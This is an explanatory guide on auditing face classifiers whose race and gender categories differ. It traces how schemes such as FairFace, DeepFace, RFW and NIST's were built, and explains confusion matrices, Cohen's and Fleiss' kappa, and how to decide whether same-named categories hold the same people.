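# Comparing demographic labels from classifiers that use different race and gender categories

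## List the categories each classifier uses and how they were made

A demographic classifier is a program that takes a picture of a person, usually a cropped face, and returns a label for race, gender or age. Most are neural networks trained on many thousands of labeled faces. For a new face, the network computes a score for every label on a fixed list, and the program returns the label with the highest score. A classifier whose only race labels are White, Black and Asian therefore assigns one of those labels to every face, regardless of how the person identifies.

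Researchers use these classifiers in audits, which check other systems for bias. A photo dataset can hold millions of faces, and an image generator can produce millions more, too many to label by hand, so researchers label and count them automatically. The problem is that different classifiers use different lists of labels. A category scheme is the full list of labels that a classifier or dataset can assign for one attribute, and a mapping is a rule that converts labels from one scheme into labels from another.

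An auditor needs to know each classifier's categories because different categories can produce different results for the same images. In a made-up example, an image generator produces 100 portraits. A classifier with seven race labels returns 50 White, 20 Latino, 10 Middle Eastern and 20 Black. A classifier with three labels, run on the same portraits, returns 74 White, 22 Black and 4 Asian. An auditor using the first classifier would report that half the portraits show White people, while an auditor using the second would report about three quarters. Both classifiers may have applied their own labels correctly. The whole difference comes from the 30 faces that the first classifier labeled Latino or Middle Eastern. The second has neither label, so it labeled 24 of them White, 2 Black and 4 Asian.

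### What audits measure

A representation audit measures how often each group appears in a dataset or in a model's output and compares that frequency with a reference distribution, such as equal shares or the shares in a population. Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) ran one on Twitter in *Who Makes Trends?*. They ran the profile pictures of about 1.7 million US users through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, and compared the people who tweeted a topic before it trended with US Twitter users as a whole. They also compared US Twitter users with the US Census and found that 18.3 percent of the users were Asian, about four times the 4.8 percent share among US residents.

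Face++ had three race labels, so the Twitter shares sum to 99.9 percent. The Census shares for the same labels (72.4 percent White, 12.6 percent Black and 4.8 percent Asian) sum to 89.8 percent. About a tenth of residents fall under Census categories that Face++ lacked, and Face++ had to give similar people on Twitter one of its three labels. If it had labeled them all Asian, the comparable Census figure would be 15 percent, and most of the excess of Asian users on Twitter would disappear. Face++ surely did not label them all Asian, but we can't work out from the published shares how many it did.

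A performance audit uses race labels to group test faces and measures how accurately a model performs some other task on each group. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, built a test set (RFW) for face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. On 6,000 deliberately difficult pairs, four commercial services averaged 90.3 percent accuracy for Caucasian faces, 86.8 for Asian, 86.3 for Indian and 81.9 for African. The error rate for African faces was nearly double the rate for Caucasian faces.

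Researchers often summarize such a row of figures by its standard deviation. Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Racial Bias within Face Recognition* that some studies use the sample formula and others the population formula. For the four RFW averages, the sample formula gives 3.4 percentage points and the population formula gives 3.0. The gap is larger for schemes with fewer groups.

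### The confusion matrix

When the thing under test is the demographic classifier itself, accuracy alone leaves out where the wrong answers go. A confusion matrix keeps that information. It has a row for each reference label and a column for each label the classifier can give, and the cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the fraction

$$C_{ij} = P(\text{classifier gives } j \mid \text{reference label is } i).$$

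Every row sums to one. If group *i* makes up a share $p_i$ of the images, then the classifier will report for label *j* the share

$$q_j = \sum_i p_i \, C_{ij}.$$

In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) showed faces from the FairFace dataset to several vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. The table uses their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, on images cropped tightly to the face. It gives the model's two most frequent answers for each reference label.

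| FairFace label | Most frequent answer | Second most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black, 89% | White, 3% |
| East Asian | East Asian, 99% | Indian, 0% |
| Indian | Indian, 73% | East Asian, 9% |
| Latino Hispanic | White, 37% | Latino Hispanic, 24% |
| Middle Eastern | White, 45% | Middle Eastern, 22% |
| Southeast Asian | East Asian, 73% | Middle Eastern, 14% |
| White | White, 80% | East Asian, 13% |

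The test set was balanced, so each group's true share was one seventh, or about 14 percent. Applying the formula to the visible cells of the East Asian column gives (99 + 73 + 13 + 9) / 7, or about 28 percent. This is a minimum, because the other rows may add a little more. An auditor who used this model to count faces in a balanced collection would report nearly twice as many East Asian faces as there were.

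The "true" labels here record what FairFace's annotators perceived. Atabuzzaman and Thomas interpret their accuracy figures as agreement with those perceptions and make no claim about the people's actual identities.

### Perceived and self-reported labels

An observer or classifier assigns a perceived label based on a face, while a self-reported label comes from the person shown. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, note that face datasets mostly use perceived labels because annotators look at a picture and ascribe a race to the person in it, whereas in other fields people may report their own.

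Neither perceived nor self-reported labels are wrong in general. Khan and Fu cite an argument by Hanna and colleagues that how others perceive a person's race affects how that person fares, which makes perceived labels a reasonable choice for studying how viewers will read a set of images. They are the only choice for generated portraits, which show no real person who could self-report. A mismatch arises when an auditor compares perceived labels with a census, in which people describe themselves. The Twitter comparison had this mismatch and also used two different lists of categories.

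Observers also disagree with each other. Chakraborty and colleagues had three volunteers label 100 of the profile pictures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 means everyone agrees), was 1.0 for gender and 0.865 for race. Face++ matched the volunteers' majority label for gender on 88 percent of the pictures and for race on 79 percent. Khan and Fu cite older studies in which observers agreed less about faces that were neither White nor Black. Category schemes also differ most on how to label these faces.

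### The schemes

The table lists the schemes that an auditor of vision models is likely to meet. FairFace's categories come from Kärkkäinen and Joo's *FairFace* (2019) and the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. The categories for DeepFace, a free Python package, come from its current documentation, PyPI's *deepface*. The research group AICIP publishes UTKFace's labels on the dataset's page. Clarifai's *New Demographics Workflow for Age, Race and Gender Classification* (2020) covers a commercial service other than Face++.

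| Scheme | Race labels | Gender labels |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace (dataset and classifier) | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | Male, Female |
| DeepFace (software package) | Asian, White, Middle Eastern, Indian, Latino, Black | Man, Woman |
| UTKFace (dataset) | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others | Male, Female |
| RFW (test set) | Caucasian, Asian, Indian, African | None in the scheme |
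| BFW, Balanced Faces in the Wild (test set) | East Asian, South Asian, White, Black, in Khan and Fu's wording | Male, Female |
| DiveFace (dataset) | East Asian, Caucasian, and one group joining Sub-Saharan Africa with India | Male, Female |
| Face++ (commercial, as of 2016) | White, Black, Asian | Male, Female |
| Clarifai (commercial, as of 2020) | Middle Eastern, White, Black, Southern Eastern, Indian, East Asian, Latino Hispanic | Masculine, Feminine |
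| Vision-language model with a list in the prompt | Whatever the list offers | Whatever the list offers |
| Vision-language model answering freely | No fixed list | No fixed list |

Nearly every classifier uses two values for gender, though using only two is itself a choice. Clarifai's heading, "Gender Appearance", is clearer than most about what a picture can show. The race column is harder to fill in because its labels were made in quite different ways, and you can't tell how from the label lists alone.

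### How FairFace got its seven labels

FairFace's categories are the basis for at least one other scheme in the table. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with the US Census categories: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They acknowledged that many people treat Latino as an ethnicity, but counted it as a race because they thought an observer could judge it from a face. They made Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian separate categories because these groups "look clearly distinct". They then dropped the Native American category and the Hawaiian and Pacific Islander category because they found very few examples while collecting images.

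FairFace's label list comes partly from a government form, partly from two researchers' visual judgment, and partly from which photographs were available. The available photographs therefore affect which groups an audit can find. An audit with a FairFace classifier will find no Native American faces, whatever the images show, because the list has no such label.

They also considered grouping people by skin color, as some earlier datasets had done. They decided against it because skin color changes with lighting in photographs, varies widely within each racial group, and has only one dimension, brightness, while race has several. In their own dataset, skin tone did not separate East Asian from White faces at all. They kept it as a supplementary measure.

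The 108,501 faces in FairFace come mainly from a public collection of Flickr photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo first drew 7,125 faces at random, had them labeled, and used the labels to estimate the racial makeup of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many images they took from each country to keep White faces from dominating. They stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces from there, so the other six groups probably lean toward people photographed elsewhere. A Latino face in FairFace, for example, is more likely to be from Latin America than one in an American newspaper archive.

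Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three new workers labeled the face, and if they also failed to agree, Kärkkäinen and Joo removed it from the dataset. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it over the whole dataset, and re-checked by hand every image where the model and the workers disagreed.

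The FairFace paper gives a voting rule but no written definition of the seven groups for the workers to apply. Khan and Fu criticize the field in general for this, saying that researchers either take racial categories as given or know them when they see them. Faces that six workers' votes could not settle were left out, so FairFace has fewer ambiguous faces than an ordinary set of photographs, and a classifier will probably score better on it than it would in use. Labels were rechecked only where they disagreed with the model's, so any mistake that the workers and the model shared stayed in the dataset.

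### Schemes with a shared ancestor

The PyPI documentation describes DeepFace's race model as transfer learning on VGG-Face, meaning that the developers took a network already good at telling people apart and retrained its last layers for a new task. The documentation does not specify which faces they used, but the project's README links the word "race" to a tutorial by the package's developer, *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, which explains the training line by line.

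The developer merged East Asian and Southeast Asian into Asian in FairFace's training data, then retrained the last seven layers of VGG-Face to predict the six resulting categories. The model correctly classified 68 percent of FairFace's test faces. Adding UTKFace to the training data raised accuracy to 72 percent, but the developer had to relabel Latino and Middle Eastern faces as Others to match UTKFace's categories. Some of that gain may reflect the easier task of choosing among five categories instead of six. The developer preferred to keep Latino and Middle Eastern as separate categories, so the final model was trained on FairFace alone.

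The weights now in the package are very likely the ones from this tutorial, because the link, the six labels and the network design all match. An auditor should therefore assume that DeepFace's race model was trained on FairFace's images and its Mechanical Turk workers' judgments. Agreement between a FairFace classifier and DeepFace is then weak evidence that either is right, because both were trained on the same data. The developer also merged the two Asian groups before training, so no later processing of DeepFace's output can separate them, but an auditor using a FairFace classifier can still choose whether to merge them.

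Clarifai's categories may also come from FairFace. The company wrote in 2020 that it had rebuilt its race model around a new dataset with seven groups, but it did not name the dataset. The seven groups match FairFace's if "Southern Eastern" means Southeast Asian. The age brackets also match those in the FairFace files on Hugging Face, an irregular series that begins 0–2, 3–9, 10–19. Parts of the announcement repeat the FairFace abstract almost word for word. These similarities are reason enough not to count results from the two classifiers as independent evidence, though they don't prove that Clarifai trained on FairFace images.

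### Labels from algorithms and from nationality

UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces from the internet, was labeled in the opposite order from FairFace. According to AICIP, an algorithm named DEX first estimated age, gender and race, and a human annotator then checked the estimates. People who check a machine's guesses tend to accept borderline ones, so the final labels probably reflect, to some degree, how DEX separated the categories.

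UTKFace is another example of why an auditor should take a label list from the dataset's original page. AICIP, which made the dataset, gives Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern as examples of Others. Kärkkäinen and Joo, in their comparison of earlier datasets, mark UTKFace as merging Middle Eastern with White. A mapping based on their comparison would put Middle Eastern faces under White, while one based on AICIP's list would put them under Others. AICIP's list should take precedence because AICIP made the dataset, although only checking the images could show how the annotator labeled these faces.

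RFW labels two of its four groups by nationality and the other two by perceived race. Wang and colleagues drew on a large collection of celebrity photographs and selected Asian and Indian people by the nationality recorded in Freebase, an online database. For Caucasian and African people, they used Face++, a commercial classifier, to estimate race, kept a person only if most of that person's images got the same estimate, and checked some low-confidence images by hand. Each group has about 3,000 people and 10,000 images. Wang and colleagues also used Face++ to show that the groups had a similar balance of men and women.

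BFW uses four groups that Khan and Fu treat as equivalent to RFW's. DiveFace has a category for people with ancestral origins in Sub-Saharan Africa, India, Bangladesh and Bhutan, among others. Khan and Fu quote this definition and describe the coherence of such groupings as debatable. No other scheme in the table puts these people together, so an auditor will have to make nearly every comparison with DiveFace through categories broad enough to hold all of them.

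### Vision-language models

A vision-language model gets its categories from the prompt. Atabuzzaman and Thomas listed the seven FairFace race labels as lettered options and asked for the letter of the best answer. For gender, they asked for a single word, "male" or "female". With these prompts, the models behave like any classifier with a fixed list of labels. The six diffusion models tested, which fill in an answer over several passes while most models write it from left to right, returned a valid race label for all 1,988 faces.

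A valid label can still be wrong. One of the six, MMaDA-MixCoT, never correctly identified a Latino Hispanic or Southeast Asian face in tight crops, and instead assigned those faces various other labels from the list. The crop also affected the results. With more background in view, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 24 to 52 percent on Latino Hispanic faces and fell from 80 to 62 percent on White faces. An auditor who records the label list but not the crop omits part of the labeling procedure.

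If the prompt doesn't list categories, the model can answer "South Asian", "Hispanic" or "a woman with brown skin", or decline to answer. The auditor then has to decide how to map the answers to categories after seeing them. This is more flexible, but the auditor can easily and unintentionally choose the mapping that gives the neater result. Writing the rules on a small trial batch and not changing them afterward is a sensible precaution.

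### How two categories can relate

Once an auditor has each classifier's category list and knows how it was made, they can take any category from one scheme and ask which of four possible relationships it has to a category in another.

Two classifiers can use the same category. FairFace's Black and DeepFace's Black are about as close to this as real schemes get, because the tutorial took the faces from FairFace and kept the Black label unchanged. The two classifiers may still label a particular person differently, but they would be making different predictions about the same category.

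DeepFace's Asian category is defined to include both FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian categories. Converting either FairFace label to Asian therefore loses detail but introduces no error. No rule can reverse the conversion, because a face that DeepFace labels Asian could belong to either FairFace group.

Two categories can partly overlap, each including people the other leaves out, as RFW's Indian and FairFace's Indian do. RFW goes by nationality, so it counts a citizen of India from the northeast as Indian. Khan and Fu note that many people in that region have features more common in East Asia, so FairFace's workers might well have chosen East Asian. For a Pakistani or Bangladeshi face, the workers had no closer label than Indian, but RFW's nationality rule would leave the person out. This kind of overlap is the most dangerous for an auditor because the names match and the output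 doesn't show that the categories differ.

Finally, one scheme can lack a category that another has. FairFace has a Latino category, but the version of Face++ that Chakraborty and colleagues used did not, which they listed as a limitation of their study. Face++ could only label Latino people as White, Black or Asian, which changed who was counted in those categories.

### Was there ever a standard?

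Algorithmic fairness researchers have not settled on a standard list of racial categories. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, 2023) summarizes a review by Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs of 60 papers on race and fairness from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. They found 14 distinct racial schemes. The most common, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white or near equivalents. Others contrasted white with non-white or Black with non-Black, distinguished more than two races, or classified people by skin tone. The reviewers found no sign that researchers deferred to an institutional list such as the Census categories, and the scheme sometimes changed within a single paper.

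Only about a fifth of the papers gave any reason for their choice of categories. The reasons included the limits of an algorithm or the available data, earlier work, and the social setting of the problem. Abdu accepts that social setting can be a good reason. A study of American sentencing and a study of Malaysian hiring, for example, should not use the same groups. The lack of explanation is therefore a bigger problem than the variety of categories.

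Khan and Fu report the emergence of a standard scheme of East Asian, South Asian, White and Black in face datasets. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding from the FAccT papers, because those papers cover algorithmic fairness in general, while Khan and Fu chose datasets whose categories matched and excluded one whose categories obviously did not. The table above supports a weaker version of their claim. Most of its fixed lists have some form of White, Black, Asian and Indian, but Face++ has no Indian category and DiveFace groups Indian with Sub-Saharan Africa. The lists differ in how they treat Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people, and none has a category for Native Americans.

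The FAccT count stops in 2020, and practice may have changed since. Atabuzzaman and Thomas still used FairFace's seven labels in 2026, which suggests that some researchers now take their categories from whichever dataset is popular. Sharing a dataset makes results easier to compare, but researchers also inherit its creators' choices, including which categories to drop because they had too few photographs.

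## Test whether categories with the same name contain the same people

Counts for categories with the same name, such as White or Indian, are comparable only if both classifiers would give that label to the same people. Often they wouldn't. For example, RFW assigns the label Indian by nationality, while FairFace assigns it by appearance.

Two datasets could put different people in categories with the same name even if they used the same labeling procedure. Khan and Fu cite studies in which people's own racial identity affected how they classified others, so different annotators may assign the same face to different categories. They also point out that a few tens of thousands of photographs have to represent groups of a billion or more people, so two datasets could easily sample different parts of the same group. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (2023),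 Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues had 98 people rate FairFace portraits for income, warmth and similar traits, and found that the ratings depended partly on the rater's ethnicity. They didn't ask anyone to label race, so this is only indirect evidence.

### Run every classifier on the same faces

An auditor can test this by running every classifier on the same set of faces, with the same crop, and counting how often each combination of labels occurs. The faces should come from the images that the audit will cover, because classifiers that agree on studio portraits may disagree on blurry snapshots. The test doesn't require knowing the people's true race, because it only checks whether the classifiers group people the same way.

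In this made-up example, classifiers A and B have the same four labels and have each labeled 200 faces.

| | B: Black | B: White | B: Asian | B: Indian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Black | 46 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| A: White | 1 | 40 | 2 | 7 | 50 |
| A: Asian | 0 | 3 | 45 | 2 | 50 |
| A: Indian | 5 | 13 | 3 | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 52 | 56 | 50 | 42 | 200 |

They agree on the 160 faces along the diagonal, or 80 percent. Some of that agreement would occur even if B ignored the faces and handed out its labels at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two labelers, corrects for this:

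$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of faces that A and B label *k*, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, $p_e$ is 0.25 × (0.26 + 0.28 + 0.25 + 0.21) = 0.25, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.73. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Overall kappa can be fairly high even when two classifiers agree poorly on one category. Treating every label other than Indian as "not Indian" gives a kappa for that category alone. The classifiers agree that 29 faces are Indian and 137 are not, which is 83 percent agreement. But because both label most faces as not Indian, chance alone would produce 64.5 percent agreement. Kappa for Indian is therefore only 0.52, compared with 0.67 for White and 0.87 for both Black and Asian. The table shows that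 much of the disagreement is between Indian and White, since B labels 13 of A's 50 Indian faces White.

Kappa also depends on the mix of faces. Suppose two classifiers each label 95 of 100 faces White and agree on 92 of the 100. Chance agreement is then 90.5 percent, and kappa is only 0.16. If the faces were split evenly between two labels, the same 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. An auditor should publish the full table of counts with any kappa and avoid comparing kappas from sets with very different mixes.

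For three or more classifiers there is Fleiss' kappa, which works from the share of classifier pairs that agree on each face. If $n$ classifiers label a face and $n_{ik}$ of them give face *i* the label *k*, then

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average of $P_i$ over all faces and $p_k$ is the share of all the labels that are *k*. Four classifiers form six pairs. If they all agree on a face, $P_i$ is 1. A three-to-one split leaves three agreeing pairs out of six, or 0.5, and a two-to-two split leaves two, or 0.33. Take ten faces, with six unanimous, two split three to one and two split two to two. The average is 0.77. If the 40 labels are spread evenly over four categories, chance agreement is 0.25 and kappa is 0.69.

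### Four datasets, four names

In their 2021 study, Khan and Fu trained four classifiers of identical design so that they could compare the categories themselves. Off-the-shelf classifiers differ in many other ways. They trained one classifier each on FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, a smaller dataset of faces labeled by ancestral origin. Each was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. Khan and Fu rotated and resized every face so that the eyes were in the same place, then trained on 80 percent of each dataset and kept the rest for testing. All four classifiers chose among Black, White, Asian and Indian, which the paper also calls South Asian.

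Khan and Fu reduced FairFace's seven labels by merging East Asian and Southeast Asian into Asian. They don't say what they did with the Latino and Middle Eastern faces, but they probably left them out, because they list only 71,781 of FairFace's 108,501 faces. If so, the study excludes the faces that human raters often confuse with Indian ones, which makes it a fairly easy test of whether categories with the same name contain the same people.

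The table gives each classifier's accuracy, in percent, measured against the labels of the dataset in each column.

| Trained on | Faces | People | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3 | 64.1 | 71.4 | 81.1 | 72.2 |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 78.2 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 83.0 | 64.4 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 76.5 |
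| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 93.0 | 80.8 |

Every figure is far above the roughly 25 percent that guessing would produce, so the four datasets have a lot in common. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets share a core set of rules. Still, the classifiers are less accurate on other datasets than on their own. The average relative drop in accuracy is 20 percent for the BFW classifier, 13 percent for the RFW classifier, and about 5 percent for the other two.

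However, those averages reflect both differences in labeling rules and how hard the photographs are. The LAOFIW classifier does better on BFW and RFW than on its own dataset, which differences in labeling rules can't explain. Comparing classifiers within a column is more informative because they are all tested on the same faces. On FairFace faces, the best outside classifier scores 11 points below FairFace's own. On BFW faces, the RFW classifier comes within a point of BFW's own, but on RFW faces the BFW classifier scores 12 points below RFW's own. If BFW and RFW defined the four groups differently, we'd expect both classifiers to do worse on the other's faces. The BFW classifier more likely does poorly because BFW's 20,000 photographs show only 800 people, too few to prepare a classifier for new faces. Khan and Fu observe that the number of people in a dataset matters much more than the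 number of images.

They then ran all four classifiers on each dataset, grouped the faces by the category the dataset's annotators had chosen, and measured Fleiss' kappa for each group.

| Category | BFW faces | FairFace faces | LAOFIW faces | RFW faces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.645 |
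| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.615 |

White has the lowest average kappa in the table, which is a problem for anyone who treats it as a safe baseline for measuring other groups. The average is low because of BFW and FairFace. On the other two datasets, the classifiers label White faces more consistently than South Asian faces, and on LAOFIW almost as consistently as Black faces. Every category has its lowest kappa on FairFace. An auditor can't apply the table's kappa for White to other datasets, because the result depends so heavily on which photographs are labeled.

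More photographs of the same people wouldn't fix the disagreement either. BFW and RFW contain several pictures of each person, so Khan and Fu calculated how often the most common label appeared across all of a person's pictures and all four classifiers. A person with 25 photographs gets 100 predictions, and if 90 are White, the score is 0.9. Some people scored very high and a substantial number scored low, so the disagreements cluster on particular people. Those people would move between categories whenever an auditor changed classifiers.

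### Conflicting rules or unfamiliar faces

Two classifiers can disagree about a face because their annotators had different ideas of race, or because neither training set contained anyone who looked similar. A larger and more varied training set could fix the second problem but not the first, because the annotators would still mean different things by labels such as "Indian".

Khan and Fu tried to separate these explanations by splitting each dataset into three parts with no faces in common and training a new classifier on each part. They ran the three classifiers on the other datasets and measured how well their labels agreed. Each classifier had learned from only a third of a dataset, so if unfamiliar faces caused most of the disagreement, these classifiers should have disagreed more than the original four.

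Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset mostly agreed more than the four trained on different whole datasets. Their average kappa was 0.596 against 0.549 on FairFace faces, 0.716 against 0.673 on BFW, 0.776 against 0.709 on LAOFIW, and 0.746 against 0.727 on RFW. The exception was the three classifiers trained on parts of LAOFIW, which agreed less than the original four on every dataset. LAOFIW is the smallest dataset, with about 3,300 faces in each part, so lack of data seems to reduce agreement at that size.

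Khan and Fu take the result as evidence of conflicting rules. I think it supports a narrower conclusion, that the *quantity* of training faces doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Random thirds of one dataset underrepresent the same groups. If FairFace contained almost no Balochi faces, all three FairFace classifiers might well make the same mistake on them and so agree. The gains are also modest, between 0.02 and 0.07. A cleaner experiment would have annotators label the same faces under each dataset's procedure and compare their labels without using a classifier.

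For deciding whether to match two labels, the cause can wait. Either way the classifiers put different people under the same name.

### Who fits the category

To find out who did not fit clearly into one category, Khan and Fu collected faces from eight ethnic groups, two from each region associated with a racial label. They picked groups that live far apart, hoping the people would look different.

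| Group | Region, in Khan and Fu's terms | Faces | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

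In every region, one group gets much more consistent labels than the other. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode stereotypes, with annotators treating Koreans as typical of the Asian category and Filipinos as much less typical. For the Black category, they suggest that the classifiers were trained on few East Africans because the datasets draw heavily on photographs from the United States, where most of the African diaspora has West or Central African origins.

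The samples are tiny. For a group like the Balochi, with 27 faces and badly divided labels, I roughly estimate a sampling error of about 0.15 in either direction. The gap between Korean and Balochi faces is much larger than that, but the differences among Filipino, Sardinian and Ethiopian faces could be due to sampling error. The way the faces were chosen is a bigger worry. Khan and Fu gathered them by hand from lists of politicians and athletes, pictures of ethnic festivals, and travel photographers' work, so they aren't random samples of any group. A travel photographer, for example, may prefer the faces that look most typical or most unusual.

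Stereotypes are also only one possible explanation for the Balochi result. The Baloch live mainly in Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, and the classifiers' only labels were Black, White, Asian and Indian. With no Middle Eastern label available, you'd expect inconsistent answers even from careful annotators who held no stereotypes.

The kappa values also have a technical problem. The standard Fleiss formula estimates chance agreement from the labels in the group under study, so when nearly all the labels are the same, kappa can be very low even though the classifiers almost always agree. Suppose all four classifiers label 32 of the 34 Korean faces Asian, and three of the four do so for the other two. Pairs of classifiers agree 97 percent of the time, but 134 of the 136 labels are Asian, so chance agreement is also 97 percent and kappa is slightly below zero. To get 0.96, Khan and Fu must have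 set chance agreement differently. They don't explain how, but fixing it at one in four gives 0.96 in this example. If they did that, the Balochi score of 0.35 means that two randomly chosen classifiers agreed on about half the faces. The groups in the table can still be compared with each other, but an auditor who runs the standard formula on one group can't meaningfully compare the result with the table. Calculating kappa for one label against all others, over the whole set of faces, avoids the problem.

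The category averages hide disagreement about particular ethnic groups. Black had the highest agreement of the four labels, at 0.78, but the classifiers still disagreed about Ethiopian faces. High agreement can come from datasets that represent a group in the same narrow way or from shared training data, and neither makes the category a good description of the people it is supposed to cover.

### What "Asian" means in Britain and the United States

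Some mismatches are easier to catch by reading definitions than by running classifiers. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, October 2025) tested the face recognition software used with Britain's Police National Database. It searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all police custody photographs. At one of the match thresholds tested, searches for people who weren't in the database wrongly returned a candidate 4.0 percent of the time for Asian volunteers, 5.5 percent for Black volunteers and 0.04 percent for White volunteers.

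The report's text defines Asian as people who described themselves as Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi or of any other Asian background (police codes A1, A2, A3 and A9). Its tables add a code, A4, that the text doesn't define. A4 probably means Chinese, because *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), the original study of the same faces, lists Chinese among the Asian subgroups. The same mismatch appears in two of the laboratory's other reports, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The October report on the police database gives one false positive rate for all 98 Asian volunteers, so a reader can't tell how much of it, if any, comes from Chinese faces.

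DeepFace's "Asian" category, by contrast, covers East and Southeast Asian faces. DeepFace would label most people in the British definition "Indian" instead, so the two "Asian" categories could easily have almost no one in common.

American usage isn't uniform either. The US Census counts people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin as Asian. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition for the US government, had race labels for American mugshots, including Asian, but only country of birth for visa, immigration and border photographs in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). In the mugshots, false positive rates were elevated for Asian people. In the immigration application photographs, they were among the highest for people born in East Asia, although several algorithms developed in China had low rates for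 this group. These two findings are about differently defined groups.

NIST's current tests separate East Asia from South Asia. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, which NIST updated in December 2025, puts people born in China, Japan, Korea or Taiwan in East Asia, and people born in Afghanistan, Bangladesh, India, Myanmar, Nepal or Pakistan in South Asia. NIST doesn't combine them into one Asian group because that would "too coarsely combine people exhibiting different phenotypes", or people who look different. It gives the example of an algorithm with a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of that ratio comes from the searched database, which held 3.4 times as many East Asian women and so offered more chances for a false match. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a separate results page, avoids this problem because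 it reports comparisons between pairs of photographs of people of the same sex, age group and region. It also lists East Asia and South Asia in separate columns.

The definition of "Asian" can change the measured error rate even when the algorithm stays the same. In a made-up example, an algorithm has a false positive rate of 1 percent for South Asian faces and 6 percent for East Asian faces. If nine-tenths of the Asian group in a test is South Asian, the rate for "Asian" faces will be 1.5 percent. If nine-tenths is East Asian, it will be 5.5 percent. Comparing the British 4.0 percent with an American figure for "Asian" faces raises this problem, in addition to differences in software, thresholds and databases.

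People were also assigned to the groups differently, since the British volunteers described themselves while NIST uses birthplace. Matching category names won't detect these differences, and it can create new errors. For example, Yucer and colleagues describe VMER, a dataset of more than three million face images that has separate East Asian and Asian Indian categories. A script that merged every label containing "Asian" would combine them.

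### When a category fails

No fixed kappa value determines whether a category passes. Khan and Fu find the absolute values hard to interpret and mostly compare them with each other. An auditor can similarly compare the agreement between two classifiers with how well each agrees with itself when the crop shifts slightly. If A and B agree on Indian faces nearly as well as A agrees with itself, the auditor has little reason to treat their Indian labels as different. If they agree much less, the label fails the test, and the auditor can usually decide what to do from the table of counts.

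Disagreement concentrated in one cell, like the 13 faces in the earlier example that A labeled Indian and B labeled White, suggests that the classifiers draw the boundary between those categories in different places. The auditor should look at those 13 faces next. If most are badly lit, the auditor should address the crop or image quality before the categories. If the pictures are fine, several people should label them independently using a written definition. If those people also disagree, the auditor should report the faces as disputed rather than choose one label.

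The other common remedy is to merge the two categories. Combining White and Indian in the example raises agreement from 80 to 90 percent and kappa from 0.73 to 0.84, but the audit can no longer show how Indian people fared. Merging makes sense only if the audit's question can still be answered using the combined group.

If it doesn't, the auditor should keep the labels separate, add the scheme's name to each, as in "FairFace Indian" and "RFW Indian", and report one result per classifier without averaging them. This is clumsy, but it shows readers that the results are for different groups. If the disagreement is scattered over many cells, only merging nearly all the categories would help, so the category must be left out of the comparison. Each classifier's own count can still appear with a warning.

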